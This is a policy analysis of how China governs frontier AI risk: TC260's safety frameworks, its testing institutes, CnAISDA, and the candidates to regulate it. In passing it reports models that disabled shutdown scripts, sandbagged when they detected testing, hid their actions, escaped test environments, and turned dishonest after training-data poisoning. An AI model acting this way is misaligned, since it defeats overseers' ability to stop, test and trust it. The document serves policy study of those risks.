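Outsiders can see more of standards work than of the Party commissions' work. TC260 publishes drafts for comment, and WG9 has admitted Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, as a member.

### Three versions of the framework

TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) a little over a year after the CAC's rules on generative AI. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came a year later. The table compares the three versions on four subjects.

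| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk: AI might copy itself or try to seize control | People must keep the final decision; suggests emergency stops | One of five governing principles; describes models that deceive their testers |
| Weapons misuse | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or design cyber weapons | Adds that terrorists could use AI to retrieve such knowledge | Adds detail on autonomous cyber weapons and on agents that attack on their own |
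| Open models | Flaws can spread to models built on a foundation model | Adds that criminals could train malicious models from open ones | Users can remove the safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | A separate risk category and an appendix on managing the risks |

TC260's treatment of loss of control has changed more than its treatment of any other risk. Version 1.0 of its framework listed loss of control last, under ethics, after discrimination and changes to the social order, and offered no countermeasure specifically for it. Version 2.0 put it first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

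Version 3.0 treats some frontier risks as already present. TC260 cites reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and entered outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 also asks whether self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

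If a model can recognize a test and conceal its abilities, that affects who can do the testing, because an evaluator with only a chat account may pass a dangerous model without knowing it. A stop button is also not enough unless someone has checked that the model will not disable it. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour calls the validity of safety tests into question. It also complains that companies design the safeguards of closed models by themselves, which makes the safeguards hard for outsiders to audit.

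Version 2.0 made less progress on weapons than some accounts suggest. Version 1.0 already covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it already included the countermeasure of keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. Version 2.0 added a fuller explanation of how terrorists might get the knowledge from a model, for instance when it looks up documents before answering. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) nevertheless counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse among the significant additions in version 2.0, and the countermeasures it quotes include the one on training data.

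Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 important because it is the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but they call its remedy unsatisfying. TC260 asked only for better assessment of how flaws spread. Version 3.0 goes further. In a state television interview republished as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that it specifies what people are forbidden to do when downloading and using open models. These limits may help discipline Chinese companies that build on the models, but they will not deter foreign criminals, and developers can still decide whether to publish the weights.

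Chinese experts close to the process have described the changes as a shift in priorities. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called it a "major leap" towards keeping the technology under human control. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so it is better evidence of what the regulator wants to emphasize than of what it will enforce.

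All three versions also cover much more than frontier safety. Version 3.0 lists hallucinations, biased algorithms, badly labelled data and robots that injure people. Like version 1.0, it includes foreign export controls on chips among the *anquan* risks. It also calls innovation the first priority. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They expected control of politically sensitive content, the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far, to remain the Party's priority.

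### Five levels of risk

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework introduced a five-level scale for grading AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on what people use the AI for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Higher-level risks should have stronger safeguards. TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt the scale, so that a health authority, for example, could decide which diagnostic systems count as major risks.

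The grading scale suits finished applications better than frontier models. Suppose a company has a model that is excellent at finding software vulnerabilities, but only thirty of its engineers use it, to check their own code. The model's intelligence would raise its level, while its few users and harmless purpose would lower it. The danger would be what could happen if someone stole the model or the company published its weights, and the model's current purpose and number of users don't measure that.

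In Version 1.0, TC260 suggested that the state register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, and require safeguards for them from design to maintenance. This would fit frontier models more closely than the CAC's filing, which still depends on whether the public can use a service, not on how capable the model is. A capability threshold would also cover powerful models that companies use only internally, but somebody would have to choose the threshold and measure models against it.

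Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI applications. In April 2026, classification and grading was still first on its list of priorities for the year, which also included agents, safety guardrails, human-like AI services, data security, and assessments of how mature an organization's AI security is. The grading standard is the most relevant to frontier oversight, provided its drafters define the top level by what a model can do.

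### Preparing for emergencies

A week after version 2.0, TC260 published a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes three types of incident: harmful content, data security failures, and cyberattacks on AI systems. A company assigns each incident one of four grades, based on the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss, and the harm to society. The most severe grade includes mass AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second includes large leaks of sensitive personal data.

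The company is supposed to prepare for incidents by forming a response team, running drills and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. When an incident occurs, the company grades it, activates its plan, contains the damage and reports to regulators if the incident is significant. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model. Afterwards the company reviews what went wrong and updates its plan.

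Much of this would help if a model began to act outside its operators' control, since the company would already know whom to call and how to shut the service down. But the guide hardly mentions frontier risks. It treats a model that teaches hacking techniques as a content problem and does not mention loss of control. Its grades also measure harm to services, businesses and society. A company that discovered in its own laboratory that a new model could design a pathogen would have no obvious grade for the discovery, because no harm would have occurred yet.

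### Agents move faster

Standards for AI agents have advanced much more quickly. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that examines how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. According to Concordia AI, it identifies 11 threats and lists measures against each. Most of the threats are practical problems such as leaked data, tools used without permission, and failures that spread from one agent to another. A few measures are more relevant to loss of control, including limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

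The report proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one or two years. These six include a general security framework, which Concordia AI expects soonest, and standards for agent testing, connections between agents, groups of agents that work together, and the grading of agent applications. The testing standard could matter most for frontier evaluation, which also has to examine what agents do.

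By July, about five months after the first official warning about OpenClaw, TC260 had issued final guidelines for companies that deploy agents. MLex (2026) reports that under the guidelines, companies should assess an agent's security before using it, strengthen its defences before deployment, restrict its permissions throughout and erase its data when they retire it. Version 3.0 then added an appendix on managing agent risks.

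A standard on biological weapons misuse would be harder to draft than one on OpenClaw. OpenClaw was in wide use, its flaws were easy to demonstrate, and any company could reduce them by restricting permissions. Biological misuse has had no comparable public incident to prompt drafters, the tests require rare expertise, and publishing detailed test questions could be dangerous. TC260 could still write a standard that specified who should test and what result should stop a release, while keeping the questions secret.

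### Chinese standards abroad

China is also trying to shape international standards, which foreign companies and governments may adopt. In November 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 cover common foundations such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

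The regulator also announced that China had worked with several other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI. It described this as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing the technology. Its examples were deepfakes and the poisoning of models with bad data, not weapons or loss of control. The total of 78 is therefore good evidence that China has experience negotiating standards, but little evidence that it influences frontier safety. Zhou's idea of mutually recognized test results would be more useful for frontier safety, but both sides would have to trust each other's laboratories.

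### Do voluntary texts change anything?

TC260 has produced three frameworks in three years without requiring any developer to test for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks could also be a form of diplomacy, since TC260 publishes each one with an official English translation and wrote the first partly to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the main audience is domestic. The CAC launches the frameworks during its annual cybersecurity week, which foreigners have little reason to follow, rather than at the United Nations meetings later in September. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in the television interview that version 3.0 is not compulsory but gives regulators a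 yardstick for judging companies. Geopolitechs sees version 3.0 as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI without rushing out new laws.

The labelling of AI-generated content seems to support them, but it doesn't show that TC260 can put a new risk on the CAC's agenda. Version 1.0 of the framework called for standards and regulations on labels in September 2024. TC260 included labelling in a draft plan of AI safety standards the following January, and labelling standards were in force by the autumn of 2025. However, the CAC's earlier rules on deepfakes already required some labels, and it had published draft labelling rules within a week of Version 1.0. The framework accurately previewed a policy that the CAC had already chosen.

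The chatbot tests in TC260's 2024 document had no legal force of their own, but companies followed them because they needed a filing to release their products. Within months, the tests had become compulsory in practice.

The same case also supports the sceptics. The 2024 document warned about deception, self-copying and weapons but included no test for them, and the more formal 2025 standard omitted the warning. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* had reported early in 2025 that plans for technical standards included frontier risks, so the drafters probably knew about them. More likely, they had no agreed test to include, or the CAC had not asked for one.

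A framework is therefore a fairly good guide to binding rules when the regulator already wants to act, has a rule to which the standard can add detail, and can check whether companies comply. Labels and forbidden content met all three conditions. For dangerous capabilities, the existing rule is only a partial fit, since the Measures cover public chatbots but not internal models, and the regulator cannot yet check compliance.

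In 2026 the Standardization Administration, 国家标准委 (2026), ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards, including one on the basic security of agent applications. Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, sees a wider shift in 2026 from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules. The agent standard could require every agent to stay within fixed permissions and every operator to be able to stop it. That would be China's first binding technical safeguard against one form of loss of control. But the standard's title refers to applications, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights may again fall outside the rules.

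## Who in China can test for dangerous capabilities?

A binding standard on dangerous capabilities would be of little use unless someone could measure them. Several Chinese institutions have started to do so by asking models for help with weapons, setting them hacking tasks and looking for signs of deception. But they mostly test models that are already public, and no known rule requires developers to act on the results.

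China spreads testing for dangerous capabilities across a network of laboratories, standards bodies and policy institutes with different specialities, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The table lists the five testers with the most relevant work.

| Institution | Who is behind it | Likely access to models | Most relevant work |
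|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Its own models, and others after release | Tests for seven kinds of severe risk |
| CAICT | MIIT | Public models, plus contacts through an industry alliance | Fangsheng test platform, ratings of code-generation models |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed | Its own models, and others after release | Safety evaluations, joint work with Singapore |
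| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Serves the city of Beijing | Models after release | ForesightSafety Bench |
| Concordia AI | Independent | Models after release | Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform |

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. The laboratory trains its own models, including the InternLM language models, and Graylin and colleagues think this has made it perhaps the most capable evaluator in the country. Its engineers are used to examining a model's internal activity and the versions saved during training. Building frontier models is a quick way to acquire people with these skills, though the British institute has shown that a tester can be good at this work without building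 them.

The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests for language and image models. It also created SALAD-Bench, whose tests cover manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 survey by the American think tank IAPS.

The laboratory's most important work for frontier oversight is a framework it wrote with Concordia AI in 2025. The framework follows what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at an intolerable level of risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line normally, as long as it keeps monitoring the model. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release.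 If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both.

The laboratory then tested recent frontier models for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed below the yellow line for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models crossed it. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they were effective at influencing people.

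The biological and chemical result was the least conclusive. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and said it needed to study the threats in more detail. To settle the question, testers would have to work out which steps in making a weapon are hardest for an amateur and whether a model helps with them.

In 2026 the laboratory published a more detailed assessment of five of the risks, which did not include biological and chemical weapons. It added 17 complex hacking scenarios in realistic computer environments. It also studied whether agents become less safe as they build up their own memories and tools, and observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In the experiments on deception, contaminating 1–5% of the training data with falsehoods was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Anyone who retrains an open-weight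 model carelessly could therefore make it less honest by accident.

These experiments go well beyond the CAC's filing tests. China's many open-weight models make this work easier because testers can remove the safeguards themselves. But testers get the weights at the same time as everyone else, when it is too late to stop the release.

To test a competitor's model before release, the laboratory would need the competitor's consent. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can legally demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, or that its findings affect what regulators approve. Those companies would also have reason to object, because the laboratory is a developer with commercial interests and could learn how their unreleased models work.

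### CAICT and the industry ministry's benchmark

CAICT is more directly connected to a regulator because it belongs to MIIT. It tests models on a platform called Fangsheng. IAPS found that its tests mostly covered subjects such as gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". A CAICT report on the platform prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI might take over from humanity, and one Fangsheng benchmark apparently checks whether a model demands rights for itself. This is a weak test for loss of control, because a harmless chatbot might repeat such a demand from a novel and a model trying to evade its operators would have good reason not to make one.

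CAICT has also assessed fifteen code-generation models and rated two as high risk. Testing these models for dangerous capabilities makes sense because a hacker can run the code they write. But CAICT has no announced power to block a model it rates poorly.

CAICT's main advantage is its contact with companies. It has a leading role in the AI Industry Alliance, which drew up a Chinese version of the safety commitments that developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). CAICT could ask these companies for early access to their models, and they might find it awkward to refuse an institute of the ministry that oversees their industry. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT acknowledged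 that AI is harder to test than conventional networks and data systems.

In July 2026 another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. It said existing frameworks were not good enough and the industry needed a standard testing platform. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human checks to reduce false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

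The benchmark is supposed to cover 31 risks in five categories. The list behind the CAC's filing tests has the same numbers, so the centre has probably adopted that list. If so, the new benchmark will test for the same risks more thoroughly but still leave out weapons, hacking and loss of control. But the project shows that MIIT is willing to build a shared state testing platform, to which it could later add tests for dangerous capabilities.

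### The Beijing institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) develops advanced models with government backing, and several of its senior figures have warned of extreme risks from AI. Singer and colleagues list BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory among the institutions that have done substantial safety evaluations. Together, the three have tested for risks ranging from harm to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

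BAAI has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. According to IAPS, however, BAAI's main contribution to AI safety has probably been bringing Chinese and foreign experts together. That may have become harder since the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organizations.

Beijing-AISI, launched in September 2024, concentrates on safety. Its director is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. In February 2026 his group published a set of tests that covers catastrophic and existential risks, autonomous agents, robots, and AI used in scientific research. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to more than twenty leading models and found widespread weaknesses, especially in those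 areas.

Beijing-AISI has published these tests online, so other researchers can check and reuse them. Because the tests are public, a regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release would need a separate, secret set.

Zeng also helped lead *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organization that grew out of China's annual internet conference. His co-leads were Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Conference staff wrote the report with researchers from Renmin University, Beijing-AISI and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, among others, and from several foreign organizations. The report does not represent the official position of any of them.

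In a comparison of 24 countries' preparedness for frontier AI risks, based on 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026, most countries did relatively well on laws and institutions but worse on technical evaluation and on verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for restricting what a risky model may do or for reporting incidents and near misses. China's difficulty in connecting its institutions to real tests is therefore fairly common.

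The report also recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. People from CAICT and several large Chinese developers contributed to the report, but they did not promise to do this testing. The report treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing at present than catastrophic risks.

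### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, which worked with the Shanghai laboratory on its framework, publishes results most regularly. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, and calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

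The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score and calculates a risk index from them. A model that is better at hacking than its predecessor but no safer will therefore have a higher index. Over the year before the first report, the highest index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

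The best scores on three cyber tests show how quickly capabilities were growing even then.

| Test | What the model has to do | Best score a year earlier | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer questions about cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploitation part | Exploit software vulnerabilities | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| CyBench | Solve hacking exercises | 25.0 | 40.0 |

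Four models were better than human experts at finding mistakes in biology lab protocols, but the models' safeguards were much weaker than that ability warrants. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused less than 20%. Concordia AI also tested the models against 31 jailbreaking methods, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resistance.

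The report assessed the risk of loss of control partly through a test of honesty, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. A low score is a reasonable warning sign, but to establish that a model could escape its operators' control, testers would also have to measure whether it can copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid detection.

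DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had risk indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that were high early on and then fell, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. The index probably understates the danger of open-weight models, because refusals lower it and users can train them away. For these models, the capability score alone is a better guide to what a determined attacker could get.

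Concordia AI's later results were more worrying. In May 2026, its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the increase may come from changes in the new version, since harder tests or a different formula can change an index even when the models stay the same. Still, the rise is consistent with the growth in hacking ability that testers in other countries have measured.

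Concordia AI is independent, so it can criticize any developer without judging a competitor or embarrassing a parent ministry. It also has the least power of the five. It can publish a warning that a model has crossed a threshold, but it must rely on the developer or a regulator to respond.

### How CnAISDA came about

China could have brought some of these testers together in a national institute, and for much of 2024 it seemed about to do so. Britain and the United States had announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. A group of Chinese experts with good government connections then began pushing for a counterpart. Singer and colleagues name Xue Lan; Zeng Yi; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Several of them had publicly warned of catastrophic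 risks from AI.

They also had a practical reason to hurry, because the foreign institutes were forming an international network. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Individual Chinese experts attended some meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) concludes that China was left out at least partly because it had no institute to send. Observers also wondered whether the organizers preferred like-minded countries, or whether Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

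Several groups of Chinese experts were also competing for the role, alongside the bureaucratic contest that Sheehan heard about. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a United Nations audience a slide about a national research network comparable to a safety institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai. Websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute, and one used the Chinese name that the official body later used.

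CnAISDA was launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a network of eight existing institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, CAICT, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT institute. Beijing-AISI was not included, although Zeng's other employer, the Institute of Automation, was. Canada, France and India had also chosen networks. Singer and colleagues point out that this structure meant the Chinese government didn't have to pick a winner among the rival groups.

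It is still unclear which part of the government is responsible for CnAISDA. Fu wrote that it had government support but did not name an agency. In 2025 Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might have backed it, which fits what Sheehan later heard. The NDRC, as an economic planner, would be a convenient neutral owner, because the CAC, MIIT and the science ministry all had stronger claims on AI safety and might have resented one another.

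### Why CnAISDA does not test models

CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, which doesn't require a laboratory. When Singer and colleagues examined it in 2025, it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year. Testing models would also have reopened the question of who was in charge, because CnAISDA would have had to choose one member's methods or ask companies to hand their models to a group that includes their competitors.

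The government may not have wanted a new tester either. Singer and colleagues believe that it backed CnAISDA mostly to take part in international discussions, at a time when its priority at home was economic growth. A network that represents China abroad does not slow down any Chinese developer. CnAISDA's Chinese name fits this explanation because it puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order.

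CnAISDA has since become more interested in testing. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, it organized a closed workshop on evaluation and standards, with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" for AI. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, says that CnAISDA will continue to advance research on frontier safety evaluation.

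But this research belongs to the members, which had their own programmes before they joined. CnAISDA could help them most by getting them to use the same tests. If Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory all tested one model the same way and reached the same result, officials would find that result much harder to dismiss than a warning from a single institute.

### What the testers lack

The most serious gap is that the institutes with the best tests have no known right to access a model before release, although the CAC can question a chatbot before launch. Some developers might give the institutes access voluntarily. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model. A developer that releases a model this way could let outside testers examine it before the final stage.

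Most companies probably won't offer this unprompted. Graylin found at the Shanghai conference that Chinese developers generally treat safety as complying with the rules and give little priority to loss of control. His co-author Paul Triolo, who attended the same event, was much more impressed by the progress of China's safety community. Both impressions can be right, since Triolo was mainly describing the research institutes and Graylin the companies that own the models.

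The testers would also need secure facilities. An unreleased model is valuable to thieves and competitors, and a useful test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain information that should stay secret. None of the five institutions has published evidence that it can test a company's unreleased model securely. The security services may have suitable facilities, and may even test models there already, but they would be unlikely to announce it.

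Staffing is harder to judge from outside. The long author lists suggest that China has plenty of people who can write and run tests. It may have fewer who also know virology or weapons chemistry, and many of the testers have other jobs as professors or model developers. Computing power is also short. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls leave Chinese companies with less of it for safety testing. Those companies want the chips for other reasons too, but long tests of AI agents do take a lot of computing. They still take far less than training a frontier model, so the government could provide enough for a national tester if it wanted to.

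Someone also has to act on a bad test result. The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, as Concordia AI summarizes it, does not give research institutes power over companies. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that China still places only modest demands on the underlying models and focuses on their applications.

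Until that changes, the Shanghai laboratory can enforce its red line only on its own models. If it found that a company's model had crossed the line, it could warn the company and report the result to officials, but the company could still publish the weights.

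## Which institution is most likely to own frontier risk evaluation?

The CAC is the institution most likely to own frontier risk evaluation, mainly because it already decides whether a chatbot can be released to the Chinese public. It would have to rely on other institutions for most of the expertise. The security services are its most serious rivals, at least for evaluating hacking risks, and there is a substantial chance that no agency will get the job.

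The institution that owns frontier risk evaluation has to make sure the tests happen, even if another body runs them. It also has to receive the results and either decide what follows or take the matter to someone who can.

### The candidates compared

The table rates six candidates on the five functions of frontier oversight. "Strong" means a body could do most of the work with its own staff and powers, "partial" that it would need considerable help, and "weak" that others would have to do nearly all of it. The last column rates how easily a body could get a decision that binds other agencies. The ratings for the security services are the least certain because so little about their work on AI is public.

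| Candidate | Technical evaluation | National-security review | Industrial-policy judgement | Diplomacy | Political authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Partial: tests chatbots before launch, but for content | Partial: reviews data and network security, not weapons | Weak: gave up its economic data work in 2023 | Weak: little experience of technical talks with foreign officials | Strong: serves a commission under Cai Qi |
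| NDRC | Weak: no known model testers on its staff | Weak: concentrates on growth and infrastructure | Strong: writes the five-year plans | Partial: took part in the 2024 talks with Washington | Partial: ties to several leaders, but an unannounced coordinating role |
| MOST with the CSTC | Weak: pays for research but has no known testing laboratory | Weak: links civilian and military research but does not police threats | Partial: knows the research, but lost high-tech industry to MIIT | Partial: has sent vice-ministers to AI safety summits | Partial: reaches Ding Xuexiang, but the CSTC does not regulate companies |
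| MIIT | Partial: its institutes test models, mostly for compliance | Partial: collects reports of software flaws | Strong: oversees the industry | Partial: two of its institutes belong to CnAISDA | Weak: its vice-premier sits outside the Standing Committee |
| Security services | Partial: skilled in hacking, no known work on biological risks from AI | Strong: this is their main job | Weak: no responsibility for growth | Weak: secrecy makes them awkward partners | Strong: Xi chairs the commission that covers their field |
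| New or consolidated agency | Strong, if it takes over existing testers | Partial: would need help from the security services | Partial: would need advice from the NDRC and MIIT | Strong: an obvious counterpart for foreign institutes | Uncertain: depends on its rank |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because being weak in diplomacy matters much less than being unable to test models or stop a release. The CAC and the security services are rated equally on those two functions. A new agency could do better than both, but only if the leadership gave it a high rank and other bodies transferred their testers to it.

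Sheehan made a similar comparison for American officials deciding whom to approach in Beijing. He recommended the CAC and its subordinate organizations for talks on mandatory testing and standards for frontier models, the NDRC for overall AI policy, MOST for the long-term direction of the science, and MIIT for industrial applications. Choosing whom to talk to is different from choosing a regulator, but his recommendations are based on what each body does now, and mandatory testing, which he matched with the CAC, is the closest of these topics to frontier evaluation.

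The NDRC could still decide which institution evaluates frontier risk, since it is supposed to coordinate the others. That would suit its role better than judging whether a model can help make a pathogen.

### Does the expertise-authority gap apply to the CAC?

The Asia Society briefing argues that as long as expertise and authority lie with different people, leaders can endorse action on AI and still achieve very little, because no agency can set a threshold, measure a model against it and carry out the resulting decision. The briefing compares this with the early nuclear age, when governments built institutions only after the technology had changed strategic competition. AI is harder to assign to one ministry than nuclear weapons were, because private companies develop it and a single model can matter to hackers, biologists and armies.

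Most of the Chinese candidates have either testing expertise or administrative power, but not both. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can test for several kinds of severe risk but cannot stop a competitor's release. The NDRC can redirect a great deal of money but has no known testers.

It describes the CAC rather badly. For forbidden content, the CAC can both test a public chatbot and keep it off the market.

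The filing tests do not measure dangerous capabilities, and the CAC again has less expertise there than the Shanghai laboratory. But expertise is probably easier to acquire than authority. Britain's institute built its technical staff within about three years, and the CAC could also hire people or pay existing institutes to test for it. The Shanghai laboratory has no comparable way to obtain the CAC's legal powers or its access to Cai.

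If the CAC contracts out its testing, it may not understand the results. Officials who have spent their careers on content control could set the wrong threshold, or dismiss an unfamiliar warning because the chatbot gave polite answers. The CAC therefore has reason to build its own technical team, perhaps within CNCERT, the emergency response centre under it, rather than rely entirely on contracts.

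### The Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. Sheehan writes that it "is involved in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities", but gives no details. He might mean tests of AI models or the ministry's older work on flaws in ordinary software.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) probably has some say in AI standards as well. One vice-chair of TC260's AI safety group comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western security researchers generally regard as part of the MSS.

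Few Chinese organizations would be better than the Ministry of State Security (MSS) at judging whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities. People who look for vulnerabilities professionally know which ones matter, and an intelligence service can work under classified conditions. But the MSS would have a conflict of interest. A model that finds unknown flaws threatens Chinese networks and could be useful against foreign ones, so the ministry might prefer to keep the model's abilities secret. The US National Security Agency, which has both offensive and defensive duties, has the same conflict.

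*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that leaked technical documents appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and perhaps for training AI to support those attacks. Beijing routinely denies conducting offensive operations. The documents do not establish that the MSS ran the platform, but they suggest that parts of the state want capable hacking models for their own use.

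### Chen Yixin's six risks

The clearest public statement of the ministry's views is an essay that its minister, Chen Yixin, published on 13 September 2026 in the CAC's own magazine. Gelonghui (2026), in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, carried his list of six risks:

- political security, as hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply
- cyberattacks, as AI speeds up the search for vulnerabilities and the writing of malware
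- espionage and leaks, including by Chinese users who enter sensitive information into foreign AI products
- technological monopoly, by which Chen means export controls, closed models and foreign control of standards
- damage to social governance from biased algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions
- changes in warfare, with the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as his example

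Only the cyber item is clearly about what a frontier model can do. In it, Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and wrote that attackers now need less skill and money. Martin points out that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. None of the six items covers biological weapons or loss of control.

The CAC's account of the dangers is closer to frontier risk. On 1 September one of its officials, Wang Lihong, listed five AI security risks at a press conference. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) has keywords that include agents, permissions and loss of control. Loss of control is also prominent in the latest version of TC260's framework, which the CAC launched the day after Chen's essay. If each agency tested for the dangers it has publicly described, the MSS would run a narrower set of tests than the CAC.

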